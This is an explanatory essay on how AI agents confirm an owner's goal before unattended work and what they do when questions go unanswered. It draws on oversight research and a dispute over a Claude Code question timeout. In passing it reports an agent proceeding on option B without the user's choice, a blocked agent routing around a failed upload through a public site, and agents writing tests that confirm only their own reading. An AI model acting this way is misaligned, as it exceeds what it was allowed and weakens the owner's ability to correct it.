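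Some programmers have the agent work from a longer written specification. GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, organises programming around requirements in ordinary language. In *Intent Formalization*, an essay on making software requirements precise enough for programs to check, Lahiri (2026) accepts that such documents make it easier to trace code back to a requirement. But he calls them "informal and uncheckable", because no program can compare them with the finished code.

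An owner can still check informal requirements. For example, an owner who wants the fiscal quarter can see that "Covers 1 July to 30 September" is wrong. Lahiri's criticism matters more after the owner has left, when only software can compare the work with the requirements.

### Asking about an example

Lahiri shows how an example can separate two readings of a request to "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reading keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. The other removes every number that appears more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Someone who sees nothing unclear in the request can immediately tell which result they want.

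TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft and two universities, confirms what a programmer wants by asking about examples like these. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. Each test gives an input and the output that the function should return.
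3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
5. The user marks the test as right, wrong or undefined, which means that the function shouldn't have to handle that input. In one version, the user can also supply the right output.
6. TiCoder uses the answer to remove and rank candidates, and may ask about another test.

At the end, TiCoder gives the user a ranked list of programs and the tests they approved, and they can reuse the tests after later changes. In one example, the user requests a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder asks whether it should accept "aa_bb_cc". The user says no because they meant exactly two sequences, which the request didn't specify.

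To choose a test, TiCoder gives each one a score:

score = min(*p*, *f*) ÷ max(*p*, *f*)

Here *p* is the number of remaining candidates that pass the test and *f* is the number that fail it. A test that half the candidates pass scores 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of them. The score is 0 if all the candidates pass, because the answer wouldn't help choose between them.

The same method would work for the customer report. Suppose the agent drafts ten customer lists, six for the calendar quarter and four for the fiscal quarter. It could ask, "Northgate's only payment was on 3 August. Should the list include Northgate?" Six lists include Northgate and four don't, so the question scores 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67, and the answer tells the agent which quarter the owner means. If the only payment had been on 10 July, Northgate would be on all ten lists and the question would score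 0.

This method can miss a reading that none of the candidates uses. An owner who wants the last ninety days would include a customer whose only payment was on 2 October, but none of the ten lists does. The question of whether to include that customer scores 0 and is ranked at the bottom, although it would expose the mistake. The agent can reduce this risk by including a few unlikely readings among the candidates.

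Fifteen professional programmers tested TiCoder against an ordinary way of working with AI suggestions. Lahiri, who helped develop TiCoder, reports that they correctly judged 84% of the AI-written code with it, compared with 40% without it, and said it took less mental effort. The study was small, used short programs, and measured whether people could tell good code from bad. It didn't test whether examples improve an agent's overnight work.

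Fakhoury and colleagues also tested the system with four language models on two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. Within five questions, the share of problems where the first suggested program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. A program played the user in this test and took its answers from a correct solution, so the answers were always correct and consistent.

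TiCoder often needed only one or two questions to find an example that matched the intended behaviour. An earlier paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), reports that the first example matched for 61% of MBPP problems and 73% of HumanEval problems. Within ten questions, the figures were 87% and 96%.

But the owner has to be able to judge the example. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that the method may not work for tests that need complicated set-ups. An example for an office report is easier to judge, because the owner knows the customers and can say at once whether Northgate belongs in the report.

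### When the finish test passes but the goal fails

While the owner is away overnight, the finish test may be the only part of the agreement that gets checked. In Claude Code, a user can set a finish condition with the command /goal, and a second model checks it after each turn. Anthropic explains that this model sees only the conversation and can't open files or run commands, so the agent's own output has to show that the work meets the condition. If the agent writes "the report covers last quarter", the second model can't open the report to check which months it contains.

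Anthropic recommends that a goal condition in Claude Code include a measurable result, a way to prove it, and limits on what may change along the way. Claude Code treats the condition as its instruction and starts work as soon as the user sets it. The agent doesn't have to restate the goal first, so an owner who wants to check how it understands the goal should do so before setting the condition.

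According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the text of the goal as both its first instruction and its test for completion. To confirm the goal, OpenAI recommends that the user describe the work in plain language, have Codex draft the goal, and correct the draft before activating it.

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists six parts of a strong goal, which an agent could fill in for the customer report like this:

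| Part of the goal | In the report example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | By 8 a.m., account managers have two pages on what customers paid from 1 July to 30 September |
| Verification | The totals match the billing database |
| Constraints | The customer records stay unchanged |
| Boundaries | Use only the two databases and the shared folder, and send nothing outside the company |
| How to choose the next step | If a total doesn't match, trace the difference before editing the text |
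| When to stop | If the agent can't get the figures, it leaves a draft and lists what is missing |

Only the first row of this goal would change if the agent had the wrong quarter in mind, though the detail makes the whole goal look thorough. An owner with thirty seconds should use them to check that row.

"All tests pass" has the same weakness in programming. If the tests for "remove duplicates" use only lists without repeated numbers, such as [1, 2, 3], both programs above pass. The agent may also have written the tests itself. If it thinks the user wants to keep one copy of each number, it will write a test that expects [1, 2, 3, 4] and a program that returns it. The tests then show that the program matches the agent's reading, which may not be the user's.

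Experts can make the same kind of mistake in formal requirements. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include every shared element.

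A blank report meets the condition "every customer in the report paid during the quarter, and nobody appears twice". A better condition is "the report lists every customer who paid during the quarter and no one else".

Lahiri proposes checking specifications for two properties before anyone writes the program. A specification is sound if it accepts correct results, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. To measure both, researchers take inputs with known correct outputs and check that the specification accepts all of those outputs. Then they alter the outputs and count how many of the altered versions it rejects.

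An agent could try its finish test on last quarter's report, if the owner was happy with it. With its dates moved back a quarter, the test should accept that report. The agent then makes four copies, each with a different fault: one customer missing, one total changed, figures for the wrong months, and no customers at all. If the test rejects three of them but accepts the copy with the wrong months, it is 75% complete on this small sample, and the agent knows to add a check on the months. But the agent can't learn from this exercise which months are right this time. As Lahiri notes, only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

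### Giving the purpose as well as the result

Armies also have to give instructions to people who may later be unable to ask questions. In US Army doctrine, an order includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose of the operation and the situation that should exist when it ends. If the plan stops working, subordinates can use the intent to choose another way to reach the same result without waiting for new orders.

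Under the doctrine, subordinates also explain their understanding in two briefs. In a confirmation brief, given immediately after they receive the order, they explain what they understand the intent and their tasks to be. In a backbrief, they explain how they plan to carry out the mission. The first is like a restatement of the goal and the second is like a plan, and the Army doesn't treat either as a substitute for the other.

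Even trained officers often interpret the same intent differently. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), US Army officer Lawrence Shattuck described an experiment in which company commanders received an order that included their battalion commander's intent, then had to decide what to do when the situation changed. They did what the battalion commander wanted in only about a third of cases. The experiment was small and involved battle plans, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an AI agent would go wrong. But the experiment shows that people can share a written statement of purpose and still disagree about what to do when the plan fails.

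In the report example, the purpose might be "so that account managers can call customers whose spending fell". Suppose the billing database is down at 2 a.m. and the sales database has only approximate figures. Approximate figures in the morning are probably more useful to account managers than exact ones on Friday, but they might be worse than nothing to an auditor. An agent told only "two pages by 8 a.m." wouldn't know whether to use them.

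Shattuck's method also suggests a way to check whether the agent understands the purpose. The agent can name one thing that might go wrong and say what it would do. For example, it might write, "If the billing database is down, I'll use sales figures and label them as estimates." An owner who needs exact figures can then object before leaving.

### A message the owner can answer in under a minute

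After a few minutes with last quarter's report and the databases, the agent could send this:

> The customer report will be ready by 7:30 a.m. It will give account managers two pages on what customers paid from 1 July to 30 September, so that they can call those whose spending fell. I'll email it only to the Sales list (12 people). Do you want July to September, the fiscal quarter (May to July), or something else? Harbour Ltd made a single payment of $40. Should I include it? If not, what is the minimum? I'll check that every customer who qualifies appears once and that the totals match the billing database. If that database is down, I'll use sales figures and label them as estimates.

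The message has about 110 words, so most people could read it in roughly half a minute. The owner could reply, "1a. 2 no, minimum $500."

The first paragraph names the reader, the months and the recipients, so an owner who wanted the report for the board can correct the agent. The first question repeats the months because a mistake there would waste 120 minutes, and option (c) lets the owner give a period that the agent hasn't thought of.

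The second question uses an example to uncover a rule that isn't in any file. The agent can't list every possible minimum, and if it asked "Are there any other requirements?", the owner might well say no. Seeing Harbour's $40 may remind them that they never count customers that small. The agent should choose a customer near the edge of the group, because it would learn nothing from asking about the company's largest customer.

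The message leaves out the database queries, which the owner doesn't need to judge, and the typeface, since an answer would save only about a minute. Its two questions also can't be answered with a yes, so if the owner replies "looks good", the agent can see that both are still open and ask again while the owner is at their desk.

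## Whether owners catch a mistaken goal when asked to review it

Suppose the agent writes "I'll cover July to September", but the owner needs May to July. The message prevents the mistake only if the owner has particular months in mind, reads the message, notices that the months are wrong, and says so. If each of these happens 90% of the time, independently of the others, the owner corrects the agent in about 66% of cases.

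Researchers have studied all four conditions, but mostly with code, plans and single actions. The results of the main experiments apply to goals only indirectly, because the experiments didn't show owners a mistaken statement of their own goal and count how many corrected it.

### Whether owners know what they want

Some owners know what they want but find it hard to put into words. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. One developer said that everyone struggles to explain a goal coherently in the 15 seconds it takes to write a prompt. Another had learned to spell out things that seemed obvious, such as which programming language to use. These owners could benefit if the agent restated the goal, because they could compare the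 restatement with what they already know they want.

Other owners haven't settled on a goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and a model labelled 7.7% of them as having no clear goal. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and Claude made the rest. People may have been happy to leave some of those decisions to Claude, and others may have been unchecked assumptions, but the figures don't separate the two.

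Owners may also change their standards when they see the work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine industry developers testing EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's output. The researchers supplied a task in which a model extracted names from 100 tweets. The developers chose criteria for a good result and marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for checks that agreed with their marks.

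Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided after seeing more examples that it was enough for most to be. Another hadn't considered whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this developer said.

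Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's criteria as they judge output, and they conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria beforehand. If they are right, an owner can sincerely approve a goal in the evening and reject the result the next morning, even though the agent understood the goal perfectly.

Nine people are too few to show that it is impossible to know one's criteria in advance, and most of these nine were judging a task they had just been given. An owner who has read six earlier customer reports has had a chance to learn what they like in one. Drift also probably affects some parts of a goal more than others. Reading a draft may change how many customers the owner wants named, but it is unlikely to change which quarter they need.

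An agent can make some of this drift happen earlier by showing the owner sample outputs before they leave. Two of the nine developers marked some outputs before they chose any criteria, and both found this useful. One of them discovered rules that weren't in the model's instructions. Another developer, who had chosen criteria first, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

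An early sample helps with criteria drift but doesn't remove it, since people who began with examples still refined their criteria as they marked more examples. An owner who sees a first page with three customers might realize they want last year's figures for comparison, but they won't yet know how they will react to a list of forty.

### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Part of the increase may come from people changing their settings, because Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time.

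Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each action in advance, which leaves them little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people who stop approving every action haven't necessarily stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

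The study also covers agents that other companies build on Claude. In these, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where a misread goal can affect the most steps. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported a person where there was none. Anthropic suggests that people may be less involved in complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because these tasks may come more often from experienced users.

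People who approve each action may not read what they approve. Before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they skimmed summaries and approved commands without examining them. One said even a long conversation could be mindless if their replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a complaint that something didn't work.

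Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and argues that clicking "OK" every few steps won't keep people safe. The interviews and Willison's comment suggest that habitual approval is common, but neither includes a count of how often people approve things without reading them.

Confirming a goal should be less tiring than approving actions, since it happens once per run instead of every few steps. But an owner who has clicked through dozens of command prompts that day may click through the goal confirmation too. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed also said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when the stakes seemed low, or when the AI had done well before. All three may apply to an owner who is leaving at 6 p.m. after six satisfactory reports.

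### What questions and interruptions reveal

Anthropic's autonomy study also covers the agent's own decisions to stop. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of its stops | Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
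|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
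| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 13% clearly concerns what the user wanted. A choice between approaches may concern the goal, as in "Fiscal quarter or calendar quarter?", or only the method, as in "Shall I use a script or a spreadsheet?" A user's correction could likewise be about a file path just as easily as about the purpose of the work.

These numbers don't show that people catch mistaken goals. Claude classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and nobody checked whether it asked the right questions or whether the answers led to the right outcome. Anthropic warns that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

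The study also doesn't report how many goals the agent misread, so it can't show what share of those mistakes users caught. Experienced users interrupt about 9 turns in every 100. If 32% of those interruptions supply context or a correction, that is about 3 turns. Users may have caught every mistake if the agent misread the goal in 3 turns out of 100, but at most a fifth if it misread the goal in 15. Experienced users might interrupt more often because they give the agent harder work, in which more goes wrong.

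### Trusting a plausible plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. They recruited 347 people online to work on six simulated tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They analysed results from 248, leaving out people who failed an attention check and four who produced mostly low-quality plans. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Three plans were correct and three had flaws.

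The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One could only watch, one could edit the plan, one could check and change each action, and one could do both. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the results for the group that only watched, along with how often the task succeeded for the group that could edit only the plan.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan, watching only | Correct result, watching only | Correct result, editing the plan |
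|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% |

On average, the people who only watched trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their trust was almost no guide to whether a plan was sound. He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they were clear and logically organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant found planning difficult and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

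The comparison is a little unfair to the participants. Experts rated the credit card plan as flawed, but it led to the right result 78% of the time, so participants could reasonably expect it to work. They failed more clearly on the currency task. That plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this rule, but 89% of people trusted the plan, and only 10% of those who could edit it got the right result.

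That flaw was in the plan's format, not in the agent's understanding of the goal. The plan mentioned both transactions, so someone checking only whether the agent had understood the request would have found nothing wrong. People might be better at spotting a transaction in the wrong currency, but the experiment didn't include such a mistake.

The trip to Japan is closer to a case of a mistaken goal. The plan was correct, but when the agent had to choose an itinerary, it usually picked one that didn't match the request. Of the people who could check each action but not edit the plan, 23% got a correct result, compared with 6% of those who only watched. Checking helped, but most of those who checked still got a wrong result, even though they had the request in writing.

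Editing plans also did harm. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered the share of correct results from 95% to 75%. These results suggest that the quarterly report example was realistic in allowing for an owner who "corrects" 10% of the assumptions that were right. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. Across all six tasks, the four groups did about equally well, getting between 47% and 56% of results correct.

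These participants were also working on someone else's tasks for a small payment, with an extra £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. An owner who has to present the report to customers has more reason to read carefully and more background knowledge. Current agents write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, but that may make any remaining mistake harder to notice.

Experienced developers rely on plans too. Several of those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful description of what the agent would do, and judged the quality of the work partly by the quality of the plan. One said he looked at the plan and objected if he disliked something, but didn't care what the agent did in between. This is encouraging for goal confirmation, because people may read a plan even when they ignore everything else. But if they don't notice from the plan that the agent has misunderstood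 the goal, their trust in the plan gives them less reason to look for the mistake later.

### Checking without finding the mistake

People can miss a mistake without being careless. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people used a programming agent to write six short pieces of Python code. Two of the agent's answers were correct, two contained an error and failed an automatic check, and two contained a "silent defect", an error that passed the check. The researchers told participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code, and participants could reread the full requirements at any time.

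Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An owner who replies "yes, definitely" may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who sounds unsure.

In nearly every case, participants did more than run the required check. The researchers followed what happened in the 71 cases:

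1. In 65 cases, the participant checked the code in some further way.
2. In 40, they looked at a risk connected with the actual requirements. Most of the others reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work.
3. In 35, their check produced evidence of the defect.
4. In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
5. In 26, they fixed the defect. Participants fixed two more without a targeted check.

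In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily expose the mistake, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund did expose it, because the total should have been zero.

An owner can check a goal in the same ineffective way. If they asked for a "quarterly" report and the agent's stated goal is a report for "July to September", the two match however often the owner rereads them. The owner will notice the mistake only if they compare the months with the report's purpose, such as a meeting about a fiscal quarter that covers different months.

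The participants compared code with written requirements, whereas an owner compares a goal with what they want. Reading code is harder than reading a sentence that names two months, so owners may well do better than 39%. But owners have no written brief to check against. The rate varied too much between tasks, from 8% to 75%, to apply any single figure to goals.

How often owners catch mistakes still affects the value of asking. The earlier calculation assumed that the owner would notice a wrong quarter 60% of the time, which made the agent's statement worth 21.6 minutes. If owners caught only 39% of mistakes, it would be worth about 14 minutes. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who only watched distrusted 14% of flawed plans. If owners caught mistakes at that rate, the statement would be worth about 5 minutes, the same as the time it takes from the owner, so confirming the goal would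 save nothing on average.

### Whether owners know enough to judge

People who knew more about the subject caught more mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions supports the same conclusion. A model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task and judged whether the session succeeded. A success counted as verified if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'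 sessions.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The model's rating of expertise depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so it wasn't independent of how the session went. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after a session ended. If the agent wrote code for the wrong purpose and nobody noticed, the session could still count as a success because the tests passed.

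People who lack the knowledge to judge an agent's work may trust it because they have no alternative. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and they "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Comparing answers may expose a random error, but two agents can easily make the same assumption about a word such as "quarterly".

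The owner of the customer report understands some parts of the goal better than others. They know which quarter the meeting is about and who should get the report, but they may not know whether the billing database records refunds separately. If the agent asks them to approve a statement about refunds in the database, they may say yes only because it sounds reasonable. The agent learns more by asking whether the report should include a customer who got all their money back.

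### Whether people say so

Once people recognise a mistake, they usually act on it. In the silent-defect experiment, people who understood what their evidence meant fixed the defect in 26 of 30 cases. In He and colleagues' study, 114 of the 124 people who could change the agent's actions did so at least once. Neither result suggests that people are too polite to contradict an agent.

People sometimes give answers that don't reflect what they think. One developer testing EvalGen twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. An owner who has already given the agent the rule "customers who paid" might similarly stand by it when an example suggests it is wrong. The agent can make it easier for the owner to change the rule by asking about the example instead of asking whether the rule still holds.

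Correcting an agent late also takes more effort. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. One found that an agent rarely got back on track when redirected, so she would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Correcting the goal before the agent starts avoids both problems, so owners who notice a mistake at that point have little reason to keep quiet.

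### What makes people look more closely

People may check better after they have seen the agent fail. Participants in the silent-defect experiment did three tasks, saw their results, and then did three more. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though about the same share of participants did some extra checking in both rounds. Their checks were better targeted, and they more often understood what they had found. Some of the improvement may come from practice, and one participant said the first results had made him suspect a trap in the questions, something owners don't usually expect in their own reports.

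The effect of a failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct answer came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as a suggestion. If it holds for office work, an owner who caught a wrong date in last quarter's report could go back to checking less carefully after a single correct report.

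*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports that people who had experienced a failure by an agent rated it as more noticeable than did people who had only considered it plausible. The first group may know better, but people asked how well they supervise can report only the failures they noticed, so their experience may make failures seem easier to notice than they are.

In a study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people checked the work of agents that operate a computer, and they found errors faster when the work was presented in a redesigned interface. The agents had already done this work, so the study doesn't show that a better interface would help owners catch a misread goal before the work starts.

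Asking the owner to choose between the calendar quarter and the fiscal quarter should help more than asking them to approve a statement that names one. In these experiments, people often accepted something plausible when nothing prompted them to consider alternatives. An owner in a hurry may still pick the first option, so the agent should say why the choice matters, for example that the last six reports used calendar quarters but Thursday's meeting is about the fiscal quarter.

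## What an agent may do when no one answers

Even when the choice between two quarters is clear, someone still has to make it. Suppose the agent sends its message at 6:16 p.m., a minute after the owner has left, and the report is due at 8 a.m. The agent has almost fourteen hours to work but can't get an answer in that time.

### The agent's options

An agent with an unanswered question has five options, which it can combine:

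- wait, keeping the run open and doing nothing until the owner replies
- stop, ending the run and leaving the owner the question and any finished work
- continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer
- proceed on a default, the choice it makes if no answer comes
- prepare alternatives, so that the owner can pick one later

Suppose the agent has asked whether the report should be slides or text, which quarter it should cover, and whether to send it only to the team or also to the forty customers it describes.

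| Option | Slides or text | Which quarter | Sending it to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait or stop | The report is late because of a detail the owner could change in minutes | The report is late, but not wrong | Customers get it a few hours late |
| Continue with other work | Calculate the figures, which both formats need | Check the data and write queries that work for any dates | Write the email and leave it unsent |
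| Proceed on a default | Use last quarter's format | A 30% chance of 120 minutes of rework | Nobody can take back an unwanted email |
| Prepare alternatives | Rarely worth the trouble | Two reports, which take the owner 3 minutes to sort out | Two drafts, both unsent |

An agent should use a default format for a report if its owner doesn't say which one they want. If changing the format later takes 5 minutes and the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, which doesn't justify delivering the report late.

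Choosing the quarter is harder because the team is expecting an email. A wrong guess would affect twelve colleagues and waste 360 minutes in total. Guessing would waste 108 minutes on average, compared with 36 for emailing both versions with clear labels. If the team can wait until 8:10, holding both versions for the owner is better still.

Sending the report to customers is different, and the agent should do it only if the owner has explicitly said yes. Holding it back by mistake would only delay it until later that morning, but sending it by mistake would show forty customers what the others pay, and the owner couldn't undo that by replying at 8 a.m.

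Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If a supplier's offer expires at midnight while the agent is still waiting for the owner's answer, the agent has in effect turned it down. The owner therefore has to decide before leaving what the agent should do about such deadlines.

A mistake can also become irreversible with time. The owner can fix a wrong report in the shared folder at 8 a.m. by replacing it, but that isn't enough once an account manager has used the report to promise a customer a discount. Before an agent proceeds on a default because the default is reversible, it should consider whether anyone would notice a mistake in time to reverse it.

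### Whether silence counts as consent

An owner who is asleep won't reply whichever quarter they want, so the agent can't learn from their silence which one they meant. If the agent had a 30% chance of being wrong before it asked, it still has that chance after an hour without a reply.

Silence is evidence that the agent is right only if the owner has probably read the message and would object to a mistake. In the earlier example, the owner's approval of "I'll cover July to September" lowered the chance of a mistake from 30% to about 15%. If the agent adds "unless you object", silence also lowers it to about 15% if the owner has certainly read the message, but only to about 23% if the owner is as likely as not to have read it.

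Even good evidence of what the owner wants isn't permission. An owner who says before leaving, "If I don't answer by seven, use the calendar quarter," has given permission in advance, and their silence at seven only meets the condition they set. If the agent sets a deadline the owner doesn't know about, it can't treat the owner's silence as permission.

Permission given in advance also has limits. This owner has agreed to a choice of dates, but not to an email to customers. Similarly, someone who switches on Claude Code's auto mode has agreed to let an automated check approve routine steps. Anthropic made that mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. A user who never chose a mode and doesn't know which one is on has given permission in a much weaker sense.

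Automatic defaults are older than AI agents. CloudBees, a company that sells software for building and releasing programs, explains how to make an automated process ask a person "Was this successful?" and assume the answer is yes after 15 seconds. The engineer who sets this up chooses the default, but the person who gets the question may not know about it. The example also records in a separate variable whether the time ran out, so later steps could tell a real yes from silence.

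Other programs tell the agent that no one answered instead of filling in an answer. When a question times out in OpenClaw, another agent program, the agent gets a failed response and can then choose among the options in the table. When an agent asks for permission, silence can count as a refusal. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a Claude Code setting that denies any step that would otherwise wait for approval, and the agent carries on with its other work. This suits the email to customers, though a blocked agent may look for another route, as one did when it turned to a public site after its upload failed.

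An agent can also mistake an automatic message for the owner's reply. A bug report, *Agent proceeds with option B without waiting for explicit user choice*, describes an agent that asked its user to choose between options A, B and C. The software then sent a standard message that the task looked incomplete and the agent should continue, and the agent went ahead with option B. An agent therefore needs to know which messages come from its owner. In November, Anthropic changed its Cowork cloud sessions so that add-on programs can no longer replace the user's answer to a question before Claude reads it.

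### The dispute over Claude Code's question tool

Claude Code has a tool that offers the user a few options. The tool used to pause the work until the user chose one, but in version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July 2026, it stopped waiting after 60 seconds. The most detailed description of this change is in nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), an opinion piece that summarises an analysis of the program by the developer Olaf Alders.

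After 60 seconds without a reply, the tool sent the model a message that the user might be away from the keyboard, with the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." A countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 seconds the question seemed to have no time limit. If a user had answered part of a question and then stepped away, the tool submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest.

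The title of the piece is misleading, because the timer applied only to the agent's questions, such as which quarter to use, and not to permission prompts or plan approvals. But nocode.tech points out that some teams turn off permission prompts or preapprove commands such as deployment. For them, a question like "staging or production?" might be a person's only chance to step in.

Anthropic didn't mention the change among the thirty entries in its release notes. A user reported it on 2 July, and the report drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. At first, users could switch off the timer only with an undocumented setting, which they shared in the comments.

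Anthropic released version 2.1.200 about two days after the report. According to the release note, question dialogs "no longer auto-continue by default", and users can choose an idle timeout in the settings.

| | Version 2.1.198 | Version 2.1.200 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Continue after 60 seconds | Wait indefinitely |
| Other choices | None documented | 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes |
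| Who chose the timer | Anthropic | The user |

Anthropic therefore reversed the default but kept the feature. A few days later, Tsukuboshi (2026) explained in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that the setting works only in a user's personal settings file, so a shared project can't impose a timer on everyone who works on it.

In Tsukuboshi's account, Claude Code takes whichever option is highlighted when the time runs out, whereas the July message told the model to use its own judgment. If the highlight starts on the first option, the order of the list determines which quarter the agent uses for the report, even if the agent has since found a memo about the fiscal year. An agent that uses its judgment could take the memo into account, but the report's owner can't predict what it will choose.

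### A safeguard or an obstacle

Thariq, the Anthropic developer who built the question tool, explained on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, why he had made the change. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and colleagues at Anthropic liked the new behaviour. He apologised and agreed that Anthropic should have made the timer optional and announced it. Some users had come to treat the tool as a "safety gate", which it was never meant to be.

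One of those users had built points into their workflow where the agent had to wait for a person. Another turned to a second monitor to look up the answer to a question, and Claude Code had continued without it by the time they turned back. The blog post *make claude code wait for your answer again* similarly complains that 60 seconds can be too little time to answer.

Some users also sympathized with the change. The critic whose article had started the discussion told Thariq about leaving Claude Code with a job that should have run for hours and returning to find that it had asked a question near the start and done nothing since. Another user described starting a job at bedtime and learning later that the agent had stopped after five minutes to ask something.

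A 60-second limit works badly for both groups. Someone who is thinking or looking something up may need several minutes to answer. Someone who is asleep won't answer within ten minutes either, but waiting ten minutes instead of one takes up less than 2% of a nine-hour night. The extra delay adds up only if the agent asks many questions one after another. So if there has to be a timer, ten minutes gives the person at the desk much more time to answer and delays the overnight job very little.

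One participant in the discussion objected that nobody should rely on Claude to prevent a disaster by asking a question, and that limits on an agent have to come from outside it. This is right for dangerous actions. The HiL-Bench results showed that an agent that doesn't notice a problem never asks about it, so a user who switches off permission prompts and counts on the agent to ask before each deployment has no real safeguard.

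But outside limits don't help confirm the goal. No permission rule distinguishes a report on July to September from one on May to July, so the agent's question may be the only check on that choice. If the agent chooses for itself when a timer runs out, the owner loses that check even if every permission prompt still works.

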